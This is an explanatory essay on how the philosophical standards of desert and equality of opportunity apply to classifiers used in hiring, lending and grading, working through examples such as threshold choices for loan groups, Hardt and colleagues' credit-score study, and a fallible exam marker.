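# Desert and equality of opportunity as standards for fair decisions by machines

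## Desert, merit, equal opportunity and classifiers

Desert and equality of opportunity are two standards that political philosophers use to judge whether a society fairly distributes jobs, loans, university places and other benefits. Desert is what others owe a person because of something about them or something they did. Equality of opportunity is the ideal that people should compete for such benefits on equal terms, though philosophers disagree about which terms are equal. These old standards have a new application because banks, employers, universities and public agencies now choose among people with the help of classifiers. A classifier is a program that uses recorded facts about a person to assign that person to a category, such as "likely to repay" or "unlikely to repay".

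Suppose that Omar applies for a trainee post at an accounting firm. The firm scores every application with a classifier and rejects Omar because his score is just below the cut-off. He might complain that he deserved the job, or that he never had the same chance as the other applicants. People tend to make these complaints together, but either can be true without the other. If Omar grew up with every advantage his rivals had, studied harder than any of them and lost the job because of a typing error in his file, he deserved it, and he had the same chance as they did to become good at the work. If he went to a bad school, gave up on arithmetic at fourteen and applied on a whim, he may well have had worse chances than any other applicant, but he still did not deserve the job.

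### The structure of a desert claim

Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, a book-length defence of giving people what they deserve, writes a desert claim as "X deserves y on the basis of z". Here z is the desert base, the feature that makes X deserving, and it has to fit what is deserved. A person can deserve a Nobel Prize for discoveries in physics but not for baking a cobbler. Omar has supplied an X and a y, but his complaint has little force until he supplies a z. Much of the philosophical disagreement about desert concerns what can serve as z.

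Lamont and Favor, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, sort most proposals about what makes people deserve income into three kinds: the value their work adds to the social product (contribution), their effort, and compensation for the costs, or sacrifices, of working. For prizes, grades and posts, philosophers often add performance, or how well someone did the task. These bases can easily favour different people. In a case by Michael Boylan, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, one man receives a puzzle that is already 80 per cent complete and finishes it, while another starts from nothing and completes 80 per cent. Rewarding only a finished puzzle would give the credit to the first man, even though the second did more of the work.

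Omar's nights of study are effort, his marks are performance, and the wages he gave up to study are sacrifice. Contribution is harder to find, since he has never worked for the firm. Anyone who thinks people deserve jobs only for what they contribute to an employer will have trouble explaining how a newcomer could deserve one.

Feldman and Skow, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, discuss three proposed restrictions on desert bases, the facts that make people deserve things. The least controversial is Joel Feinberg's aboutness principle, under which a person can deserve something only because of a fact about that person. The responsibility principle requires that the person also be responsible for that fact, but it has counterexamples. Diners poisoned by a careless restaurant deserve compensation, although they did nothing to bring the poisoning about. Under the temporality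 principle, a person can't deserve something before having the base for it, which would explain why it seems wrong to punish a man today for a crime he will commit next year. Most philosophers accept this principle and treat desert as backward-looking, but a few reject it.

Good consequences are not a desert base either. An innocent man does not deserve punishment just because punishing him would deter others. Lamont and Favor separate incentives from desert for a similar reason. A firm offers a bonus as an incentive to attract staff, whereas it pays staff what they deserve in response to work they have done. One payment can do both, but the reasons for it remain different. An employer who says "she would be good for our profits" has given a reason based on future benefits and has not yet said anything about what she deserves.

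Rules create claims that are easy to mistake for desert. If the firm announces that everybody with a score of at least 0.60 gets an interview, an applicant with 0.62 has a claim to one, whatever sort of person she is. Feldman and Skow call such a claim an entitlement. Other philosophers call it institutional desert, and call what people deserve before any rules exist "pre-institutional desert". A rich and vicious grandson who inherits everything under a valid will is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. Mulligan gives the similar example of a known murderer who goes free because of a procedural error. People can also deserve something they are not entitled to. An athlete who trains for years for a competition that the organisers then cancel deserved a chance to compete, though no rule entitled her to one.

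Some philosophers doubt that anyone can deserve anything before there are rules. They point out that nobody can deserve first place in a motor race in a world without motor races. By the same reasoning, nobody can deserve a trainee post if no firm offers one. The usual reply is that the race explains why the winner should get this particular trophy, while her good driving and effort explain why she should get anything at all. The reply matters because, if the rules in force settled what people deserve, a strong slave would deserve to work unpaid in the cotton fields under a law that sent strong slaves there. Feldman and Skow rightly find this preposterous. It would also mean that Omar could never object that the firm had put its cut-off in the wrong place.

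### Merit and desert

Most employers would answer Omar by appealing to merit and saying that somebody better got the job. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, defines merit as the qualities of a person that help the institution offering the benefit to reach its goal. Nobody has merit in the abstract, because institutions have different goals. Intelligence and diligence look like merits everywhere only because nearly every employer can use them. An employer whose goal is a small wage bill could consistently rank applicants by how little pay they would accept, treating those who would accept the same pay alike, but few people would call the result a meritocracy.

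The same three writers hold that desert depends on how well people have done on the dimensions on which they could expect decision makers to judge them. Suppose one student worked diligently through school and another skipped classes, but both would now serve an employer equally well. The diligent student still has a claim that the other lacks, because she had good reason to believe that the work would help her get such a job.

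Applicants who may take parental leave are the main example. An employer wants staff who will work without a break and stay indefinitely. Among applicants with the same skills, those who plan to start a family are less likely to do either, so they serve the employer's goal less well and, by that measure, have less merit. Because of how couples still divide childcare, most of those who lose out are women. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that the employer should assess all these applicants alike, since they made the same investment in becoming good at the job. *Equality of Opportunity*, in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a rule that marks down people who may need extended leave as a possible case of indirect discrimination, because it disadvantages women without mentioning sex.

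The parental-leave verdict is persuasive, but its justification needs examining. If applicants deserve the job because they reasonably expected skill to be what counted, then their desert depends on what employers have led people to expect. If every employer announced for twenty years that availability counts too, applicants would lose that expectation, and presumably the desert that depends on it. Desert of that kind looks much like entitlement under unwritten rules. Mulligan would not accept it, because he thinks that institutions cannot create the basis for desert and that their rules should follow what people deserve. One can defend the verdict on his terms by holding that skill and effort are the right bases for a job whatever employers announce. But that defence requires an argument for those bases and against the others, and the employer who must cover for an absent trainee is entitled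 to hear it.

Philosophers use "merit" and "desert" differently. Mulligan makes merit the basis of desert, so the most meritorious applicant is almost always the most deserving, with rare exceptions such as Adolf Hitler applying to teach art. David Miller, whose distinction appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "desert" only for results a person is responsible for and "merit" for admirable qualities in general. A handsome man can therefore merit admiration for his looks without deserving it. For classifiers, the definition that refers to an institution's goal is the most useful, because building a classifier requires first choosing a goal for it.

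### Three views of equal opportunity

Omar's other complaint, about his chances, also means different things to different philosophers. On the most modest of the three main views, formal equality of opportunity, it is enough that positions are open to all and go to applicants on relevant qualifications alone. Arneson, in the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, spells out what this involves in a market. Firms advertise their vacancies, accept applications from anyone and choose the applicant who is most qualified by criteria relevant to the work. Banks lend according to expected profit. Drawing lots among the applicants would violate formal equality if the firm had an affordable way to tell who was better. (In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that replaced Arneson's, "formal" covers only the absence of bars and discrimination,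 and selection of the best qualified has a name of its own, "meritocratic".)

John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity demands more than formal equality. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it "should have the same prospects of success regardless of their initial place" in society. Mulligan illustrates the difference with a race. Officials who add a minute to every black runner's time violate formal equality. If they time everyone honestly, but black runners grow up malnourished while white runners have elite trainers, the race satisfies formal equality but not fair equality.

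Luck egalitarians go further still and hold that inequality is unjust when it comes from unchosen luck rather than responsible choice. Ronald Dworkin supplied much of their vocabulary. In his terms, someone who buys a share that rises has good option luck, because they could have declined the gamble, while someone hit by an unforeseeable meteorite has bad brute luck. Upbringing and genes are also brute luck, and luck egalitarians count them among a person's circumstances, the factors that affect how someone fares but for which they are not responsible.

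Lamont and Favor retell an argument that Brian Barry offered as a reconstruction of Rawls. People who hold the formal view object to hiring by race or sex because nobody controls their race or sex. But children don't control their family's wealth or their natural talents either, so the same objection applies to advantages that come from talent or from good schooling that only some parents can buy. Anyone who accepts the original reason therefore seems to have no principled way to stop at the formal view. A defender of that view might avoid the problem by giving a different reason for it, such as that everybody gains when capable people do the work that needs doing. Talent would then still justify unequal success, while sex would not.

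The three views conflict in a case where Omar has a rival, Ruth. She scored 80 on the firm's numeracy test and he scored 70, so she got the trainee post. Suppose each would have scored 64 with ordinary schooling, average aptitude and a normal amount of practice. Ruth's parents paid for years of tutoring, which added 12 marks to her score, and her extra practice added another 4. Omar's natural aptitude for numbers added 6 to his.

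Under formal equality, Omar has no complaint, because he and Ruth could both sit the test, numeracy matters to the job, and her 80 beats his 70. Under fair equality he has a strong one. Someone with his aptitude and willingness to practise, but with Ruth's parents, would also have had the 12 marks from tutoring and scored 82, enough to take the job. A luck egalitarian agrees about the tutoring but adds that Omar's aptitude for numbers is also luck. Without the marks due to tutoring and aptitude, Ruth leads by 68 to 64 on practice alone. She may fairly end up better off than Omar, though luck egalitarians differ on how much, and his talent gives him no claim over her.

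Real cases don't come with figures like these. Lamont and Favor observe that nobody seems able to divide people's talents into a natural part and a part for which they are responsible, and even Ruth's extra practice may owe something to having a quiet bedroom. Omar may also have suffered an injustice that the accounting firm did not commit, which leaves open who should answer his complaint. Fair equality is a standard for schools, taxes and inheritance at least as much as for hiring. Luck egalitarians care about how whole lives go, and can tolerate unequal chances of a particular job if people's overall prospects are equal.

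Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a middle position on which the firm must do some of the correcting itself, by assessing applicants as they would have been with comparable opportunities. They warn that, taken to its conclusion, this could oblige a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it but would have been able to if history had gone better. They draw on the economist John Roemer's idea that the dispute is about "when the competition starts". Ruth's tutoring was a head start if the competition starts in childhood, but part of her preparation if it starts when the firm posts the vacancy.

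For Mulligan, at least, "I deserved it" and "I never had the same chance" turn out to be connected. He argues that people cannot fully deserve jobs or income without fair equality of opportunity, and he gets there through the aboutness principle. Some of Ruth's marks are partly a fact about her parents, and she cannot deserve a job because of what her parents did. The point weakens her claim without cancelling it, as he accepts, and it does nothing on its own to show that Omar deserved the post instead. (Rawls thought that unearned natural talent could not ground such claims either, which Mulligan denies.)

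### How a classifier works

The program that turned Omar away is a classifier, which is built from records. The accounting firm has a file on each trainee it hired in earlier years. Each file contains features, which are facts the firm knew when the person applied, such as a test mark or months of experience. It also contains the true label, which is the recorded outcome the firm would like to predict for new applicants, such as whether the trainee had a good rating from a supervisor after one year. A learning program searches for a formula that turns the features of past trainees into numbers that agree with their labels as closely as possible, high for people with a good rating and low for the rest. The firm then applies the formula to applicants whose label nobody knows.

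A very small classifier might use this one:

score = 0.007 × test mark + 0.01 × months of experience

Omar and Ruth each have six months' experience. His score is 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55, and hers is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Working classifiers may use hundreds of features and formulas that would fill many pages, but their output is often still a number for each person. If the formula fits well, a score of 0.55 means about 55 in every 100 past trainees with that score went on to get a good rating.

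To turn scores into decisions, the firm sets a threshold, here 0.60, and accepts everyone who scores at or above it. The threshold depends on how many places the firm has and how much worse the firm thinks it is to take on a poor trainee than to turn away a good one, so the data do not determine it.

To learn how well the rule works, the firm can try it on 100 past trainees who played no part in the search for the formula and whose ratings are on file. Suppose it finds this:

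| | Good rating after a year | No good rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.60 or above: accept | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Score below 0.60: reject | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable true label who receive the favourable decision. Fifty trainees had a good rating and the rule accepts 45 of them, so the rate is 45/50, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people with the unfavourable label who receive the favourable decision, which here is 15/50, or 30 per cent. The predictive value of an acceptance is the share of accepted people who have the favourable label, here 45/60, or 75 per cent. The true positive rate and the predictive value are easy to confuse because the same 45 people are the numerator in both. A capable applicant will care about the true positive rate, the chance that the firm accepts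 someone who would do well. The employer may care more about the predictive value, the chance that someone it accepts will do well.

Moving the threshold changes all three. With a cut-off of 0.70, the firm might accept 36 of the good trainees and only 4 of the others. The predictive value rises to 36/40, or 90 per cent, and the false positive rate falls to 8 per cent. But the true positive rate drops to 72 per cent, because the firm now turns away 14 good trainees instead of 5.

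The same table can be drawn up separately for each protected group, meaning each group whose treatment one wants to compare, such as men and women. Many statistical tests of fairness check whether one of these rates is the same in each group. Computer scientists call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity", a much narrower idea than the philosophers' ideal of the same name.

### Recorded labels and judgements of desert

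The true positive rate measures the share of deserving people who got what they deserved only if the label identifies the deserving. The firm's only label is a supervisor's rating, which may not do that.

One difficulty is that Omar's label lies in the future, and it will never exist because the firm turned him away. The firm instead has a score that reflects how other people with similar features turned out. The aboutness principle rules out their careers as grounds for what Omar deserves, and the temporality principle rules out his own career because it has not happened. His test mark and experience are past facts about him and could serve as desert bases, but the formula gives them weight because they predict ratings. It would also give weight to his postcode if postcodes predicted ratings.

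The firm's choice of label matters just as much. If it replaces "good rating" with "still here after three years, with no long absence", applicants who may take parental leave drop down the ranking although their skills have not changed. Even if the new classifier had a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero, and so sorted people perfectly by merit in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's sense, it would deny some of them what they deserve. Neither label records how people acquired their abilities, so the supervisor's rating of Ruth's work will include the benefits of her tutoring.

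Arneson gives cases in which it is hard to say who is best qualified, even though "qualified" sounds more factual than "deserving." A mediocre hockey player who gets into brawls may sell more tickets than a better player. A carpenter who refuses to do shoddy work is of little use to a firm that builds cheap houses. The less able of two lawyers may have wealthy friends who would become clients. Arneson defines the best qualified applicant as the one whose hiring would most advance the enterprise's morally legitimate aims by means that are not themselves wrong. He concedes that this definition allows the law firm to hire the lawyer with wealthy friends. Someone must also decide which aims are legitimate, and that can't be determined from the firm's past files, which show only what the firm wanted.

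Even an accurate label can mislead. Mulligan imagines a factory in a racist society where the best applicant for a job making widgets, Matt, is black, and the other workers would sabotage his work if he were hired. His output would be low, and the factory would count it correctly. A classifier trained on such counts would give low scores to later applicants whose features resembled Matt's. Mulligan thinks Matt deserves the job regardless, because he is the best widget maker. To make the label match that verdict, someone at the factory would have to work out how many widgets Matt would have made among decent colleagues and record that figure instead of the true count.

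## Lending to people who would repay

A bank that lends by score can use borrowers' repayment records as its labels, while the accounting firm that turned Omar away relied on a supervisor's opinion. This makes lending a good place to look for a classifier's label that coincides with a fair claim to the benefit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Hardt, Price and Srebro, introduced the equal opportunity measure and used lending as its case study.

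### Three formulas

An obvious way to stop a lender discriminating by race is to delete race from its data. Hardt and colleagues think this ineffective, because the remaining features often reveal a person's race between them. They then consider demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Write D = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a person who repays, and G for the person's group. P(D = 1 | G = a) is then the share of group a that the lender approves, and demographic parity is

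P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others raised two objections to requiring equal approval rates across groups. First, a lender could meet the requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This may happen without malice if the lender has few records on the second group. Second, where the groups repay at different rates, a lender would fail the requirement even if it approved exactly the people who would repay.

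The equal opportunity measure avoids the second objection by looking only at people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

These are the two groups' true positive rates. Equalized odds adds the same demand for people who would default, so that the false positive rates match as well:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive value parity. Real lenders make mistakes, so they generally can't satisfy both when groups repay at different rates.

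### Moving the thresholds

Suppose a bank sorts applicants from two groups into four score bands, and the repayment rate in each band is the same for both groups. In the third band, for example, 60 per cent of applicants from each group repay.

| Score band | Share who repay | Group A applicants | Of whom would repay | Group B applicants | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 90% | 100 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
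| Second | 80% | 90 | 72 | 90 | 72 |
| Third | 60% | 20 | 12 | 120 | 72 |
| Bottom | 30% | 20 | 6 | 60 | 18 |
| Total | | 230 | 180 | 290 | 180 |

The bank earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £300 on each default, so it breaks even on people with a 75 per cent chance of repaying. It therefore approves the top two bands in both groups and makes £10,800. Each group contains 180 people who would repay. The bank approves 162 of them in group A, a true positive rate of 90 per cent, but only 90 in group B, a rate of 50 per cent.

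One way to equalize the rates is to lower the threshold for group B so that its third band qualifies. Group B's rate rises to 162/180, or 90 per cent. The bank lends to 120 more people, of whom 72 will repay and 48 will default, and its profit falls by £7,200. Nobody in group A loses a loan. But the bank still refuses the 20 people in group A's third band, who are as likely to repay as the newly approved borrowers, and 12 of them would have repaid.

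The bank could also raise group A's threshold and refuse its second band, which would make both rates 50 per cent. Seventy-two good borrowers in group A would lose their loans, nobody in group B would gain one, and the bank would give up only £1,800. A bank told only to equalize the rates as cheaply as possible would do this. If group A were ten times as large, raising its threshold would cost £18,000, and the bank would lower group B's threshold instead. So whether the measure helps the group with the lower rate can depend on the size of the other group.

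The procedure that Hardt and colleagues propose leaves the score alone and needs only a record of scores, groups and outcomes. The lender finds the true positive rate that costs it least and gives each group the threshold that produces that rate. Equalized odds is harder to reach, because one threshold per group seldom makes both error rates match across groups. With group B's threshold lowered, for example, the bank approves 56 per cent of group A's defaulters and 62 per cent of group B's. To match both rates, the lender usually has to set two thresholds within a group and choose at random among the people whose scores fall between them. Under equalized odds, the error rates for every group can also be no better than the score allows for the group whose repayment it predicts worst.

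In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) found that, of all possible decision rules, those with the best trade-offs between a lender's gain and fairness to groups always use group-specific thresholds on the chance of repaying. When the aim is equal true positive rates, these thresholds are minimums, so people more likely to repay still come first within each group. For some other fairness measures, including predictive value parity, the best rule can prefer people less likely to repay, which would be hard to justify on merit to a rejected applicant.

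### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for Asian, white, Hispanic and black people. The scores range from 300 to 850. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 18 per cent of people with that score defaulted. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that a lender profits from anyone with at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting, and calculated what share of the maximum possible profit the lender would keep under each rule.

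| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; it sets the most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Race blind | Use one threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equalize true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equalize true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equalize approval rates | 69.8% |

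Among people who would not default, black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under the race-blind rule. Equal opportunity removed that gap and cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

The percentages depend on the definition of default. A person who misses payments on a store card but would have kept up with this loan counts as a defaulter. At a score of 620, the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2 per cent, against 18 per cent for default on any account. The three computer scientists chose the broader definition because the differences between the rules are clearer when defaults are frequent. That is reasonable in an illustration, but it means their "non-defaulters" are not quite the people who would repay this loan.

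### Whether a future repayer deserves the loan

Suppose Omar, who belongs to group B and scores in the third band, asks the bank for a loan to take an accounting course. The bank refuses him, although he would repay it. The refusal counts as a mistake under the equal opportunity measure, but it is less clear that he deserved the loan.

The temporality principle rules out his repayment as the desert base, because he has not repaid this loan and now never will. A better proposal is that he deserves the loan because he is reliable, and that repaying it would only have been evidence of this. But Y doesn't record reliability. Suppose all 120 people in group B's third band are equally honest and careful, and 48 of them will default because their employer is about to close. On the day they apply, nothing they have done distinguishes those 48 from the other 72. If reliability is the base, all 120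 deserve the loan equally, yet the true positive rate covers only the 72 whose employers stay open. In real cases, the difference between people who repay and people who default will come partly from character and partly from luck, and the label doesn't distinguish the two.

Income raises a similar difficulty, which Hardt and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary cases. In one, the most accurate score combines evidence of financial conduct with a marker of the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, the groups differ in wealth, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. They chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases. Any test based only on those three things must therefore give the same result for both lenders, and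 both fail equalized odds. Someone who holds the formal view of equal opportunity would probably object only to the profiling. A luck egalitarian could also object to the wealth score if the wealth was inherited. Correcting that score to satisfy equalized odds means giving different scores to equally wealthy people from different groups. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither passing nor failing their test proves whether a lender is fair.

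A real bank would also struggle to measure its true positive rate. The table of bands shows how many refused applicants would have repaid, but a bank learns whether people repay only if it approves them. With its original threshold, it would see that 90 of its 110 borrowers from group B repaid, but it would not know about the 90 refused applicants who would also have repaid. If it calculated the rate from its own records, it would get 100 per cent for both groups. The credit-score study partly avoided this problem because its label covered people's accounts with any lender.

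A lender might answer that none of this matters, because a loan has to be repaid whatever the borrower's character. The chance of repayment is the relevant qualification for a loan, just as numeracy is for a trainee accountant, and a bank that selects on it satisfies formal equality of opportunity. An industry participant in a 2026 interview study of American lenders gave a version of this answer, saying that Black applicants might have lower credit scores, but that the higher default rate observed among them was a business justification for the gap.

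This is a good defence of using repayment as the label, but it also counts against the equal opportunity measure. If people qualify by their chance of repaying, Omar and the 20 people in group A's third band are equally qualified, and a bank that lowers the threshold only for group B treats them differently. The lender's principle supports the race-blind rule, which sets a single break-even point for everybody.

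The best argument for equalizing the rates, made by Hardt and colleagues, is that it moves the burden of imperfect prediction from applicants to the lender, which can pay for better data when applicants cannot. The bank refuses Omar because it cannot tell him apart from people who will default. It refuses half of group B's good borrowers for this reason and a tenth of group A's, so group B bears most of the burden. The argument does not require that Omar deserve a loan, but it does require that the lender bear the burden. When the bank equalized the rates by raising group A's threshold, 72 good borrowers in group A bore most of it.

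### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

A loan is an odd thing to deserve, since it can harm the person who gets it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this by letting credit scores change after the lender's decision. In their simulation a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. For someone whose chance of repaying is p,

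expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p)

The expected change in a borrower's score is zero when the probability of repayment, p, is two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when p is four-fifths, so it refuses some people whom a loan would probably help. But if a fairness rule makes the bank lend to people whose p is below two-thirds, those loans lower their average score.

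By these figures, if the bank lends to group B's third band, the 72 people who repay gain 5,400 points in total and the 48 who default lose 7,200. The higher bands gain enough to offset this loss, so group B's average score still rises, but by about 7 points instead of the 13 it would rise under the bank's original threshold. Liu and colleagues call this smaller rise "relative harm" and reserve "active harm" for a fall in the group's average.

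They proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each improve, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average score. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to that group if the bank was already approving a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's. In their model, maximizing profit never lowers the group's average score if every loan the bank expects to profit from is also expected to raise the borrower's score. Using the same credit data, restricted to black and white borrowers, they found that demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the rules lowered that score.

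The model assumes that a refusal does not change the applicant's score, and it covers only one round of lending. It also judges the result by a group average, which would not show that 48 people's scores fell. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, as it well might, the fairness rules are more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest trying to raise the group's average score directly while limiting lost profit, but that requires knowing how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that estimates these effects from records of what happened after an earlier classifier's decisions, so nobody has to supply a formula for them in advance.

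In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when greater fairness would end up costing the lender nothing. They gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1 in the lender's objective, set lending thresholds using the existing population, and measured the results after scores had changed. In their main simulations, fairness meant lowering the refusal rate of whichever group had the highest, a default cost the lender five times its profit on a repaid loan, and a refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50 points. When repayment added 75 points, for every weight below about 0.19 some fairer policy would have made the lender or the worse-off group better off without making the other worse off. At 0.19, the threshold for black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the threshold for white applicants did not change. The lender gained because many of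 the new borrowers repaid and became safer customers.

The result did not hold for a rule that narrows the gap between the two groups' refusal rates. That rule also raised the threshold for white applicants, much as the bank in the example could raise it for group A, and the lender then did best by ignoring fairness altogether.

Valdrighi and colleagues point out a further problem that particularly affects the equal opportunity measure. If a refusal damages people's finances more than a default would, a lender can reduce the number of good borrowers it turns away by refusing more people, because some of them will then stop being good borrowers. The measure improves even though the applicants are worse off. Anyone who treats Y as a fixed fact about what a person deserves will miss this, because the lender's decisions help determine who would repay.

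### What lenders measure

American lenders have had to test for discrimination for decades, and their tests are rather different from the formulas. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how this testing is done. Every regulated institution they heard about had a team for it, but methods varied widely. Common tests included the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's, and the standardized mean difference, which compares groups' average scores. Neither depends on who repaid, so both are closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity.

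One institution did consider repayment. It compared the default rates its model predicted for black and white borrowers with their past default rates, and treated the model as low risk if the gap between the groups had not grown. The bank in the example would pass this test because its score predicts each group's repayment rate exactly, even though it refuses half of the group B applicants who would repay.

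Most lenders would have difficulty measuring true positive rates by race. Except for mortgages, they generally do not collect applicants' race, and many estimate it from surnames and addresses. The rates are also noisy for small groups, as Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis that recommends statistical tests in place of single figures. If a sample contains only ten good borrowers from some group, one decision changes the group's rate by ten percentage points.

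Separate thresholds face a more basic obstacle, because they make a person's group part of the decision. Black and colleagues found that many firms, fearing a charge of deliberate discrimination, keep data on race from the people who build their models and have a second team run the fairness tests. One engineer said that modellers were told to change a model but could not see the results they needed to work out how. The usual remedy was to remove one feature at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap between groups narrowed. A few firms searched thousands of alternative models for the fairest one that performed no more than 1 or 2 per cent worse, while others would accept no loss in performance.

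Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact means unjustified gaps in outcomes that arise without intent to discriminate. Courts have consistently read the Act itself as covering such gaps, so lenders may still face claims. It is uncertain how much lenders will continue to test their models for fairness. One interviewee said the firm would not review its models for fairness at all without the legal risk.

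## Marking papers and which errors are unfair

An exam paper is a better basis for desert than the future repayment of a loan. It is the student's own work, already finished, and hardly anyone denies that a better paper deserves a better grade. If someone could find out for certain which papers deserve an A, the true label and the desert base would be the same. The remaining problem would be who should bear an imperfect marker's mistakes.

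Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) imagine such a marker in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They adapted the example from a smaller one in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), where Long argues for the opposite conclusion about what it shows.

### The 606 papers

A teacher grades 606 papers, 303 by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students, by following the recommendations of a fallible algorithm. Each paper gets an A or a B. A separate test that never errs then shows which grade each paper deserved.

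| Buddhist students | Deserves an A | Deserves a B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Graded B | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 102 | 201 | 303 |

| Muslim students | Deserves an A | Deserves a B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded A | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Graded B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 201 | 102 | 303 |

The rows contain the predictive values. Two of the three Buddhists with an A deserved it, as did 200 of the 300 Muslims with an A. Of the Bs, 200 out of 300 were right for Buddhists and 2 out of 3 for Muslims. All four shares are two thirds, so a grade is equally reliable whoever receives it, and the marker satisfies predictive value parity. With D = 1 for an A and Y = 1 for a paper that deserves one, that test is

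P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = b), for d = 1 and d = 0

Of the 102 Buddhists who wrote an A paper, 2 received an A, a true positive rate of about 2 per cent. Of the 201 Muslims who wrote one, 200 received an A, a rate of over 99 per cent. The false positive rates are 1/201 for Buddhists and 100/102 for Muslims. The marking fails equalized odds because both rates differ between the groups, by almost as much as possible.

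The marker grades 202 of the 303 papers in each group correctly. Loi and colleagues call this a significant improvement on an uninformed guess, but someone who gave every Muslim an A and every Buddhist a B, without reading the papers, would grade 201 correctly in each group. A university that checked only the predictive values would not know how close its marker was to grading by religion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, comparative accounts of fairness share the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Both tests arguably respect this principle. Equalized odds compares students whose papers deserved the same grade, whereas predictive value parity compares students who got the same grade.

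### Why both tests cannot hold

One might hope for a marker that passes both tests. To see why there usually isn't one, let p be the share of a group's papers that deserve an A, t the group's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. Among N papers, the marker gives N × p × t deserved As and N × (1 − p) × f undeserved ones. Dividing one by the other gives

deserved As / undeserved As = p/(1 − p) × t/f

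This ratio determines the predictive value of an A, so a ratio of 2 to 1 means that two thirds of As are right. The formula gives 102/201 × 3.94 = 2 for Buddhists and 201/102 × 1.01 = 2 for Muslims. The ratios are equal only because a large difference in t/f cancels the difference in p.

Equalized odds rules out that cancellation, since it makes t and f the same in both groups. If p still differs, the ratio of deserved to undeserved As must differ too, and so must the predictive value of an A. The one useful exception is f = 0, when nobody gets an undeserved A and every A is right in both groups. The same reasoning applies to the Bs:

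deserved Bs / undeserved Bs = (1 − p)/p × (1 − f)/(1 − t)

Here the groups can agree only if t = 1, so that nobody gets an undeserved B. A marker with f = 0 and t = 1 makes no mistakes. Both tests can therefore hold only if the marking is perfect or the groups have equal shares of A papers. (A marker who got every single grade wrong would also pass both, but no university would want one.)

Demographic parity doesn't solve the problem, because it generally conflicts with each of the other two tests when the true label is correlated with group membership (Beigang 2022, *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*). Beigang suggests that people have been using one test to judge both predictions, which should be accurate and unbiased, and decisions, which should distribute some good justly. The standards for the two need not be the same. A grade is both a prediction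 and a decision. An employer reads it as evidence about the student and wants an A to mean the same thing whoever holds it, while the student wants it as a reward for the paper.

### Fair equality of chances

Loi and colleagues think that the choice between the tests depends on what justifies unequal benefits in the case at hand. Their principle, fair equality of chances, uses three variables. The justifier, J, is whatever makes it just for one person to receive more than another, which may be desert in the ordinary sense but could also be need or responsibility. G is a person's group, where the group matters in many areas of social life and membership does not itself justify getting more. U is the benefit or harm that the person receives. The principle requires that, for every value j of the justifier and every pair of groups g and g′,

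E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′)

where E is the expected, or average, value. In words, people with equally good claims should have the same prospects whichever group they belong to.

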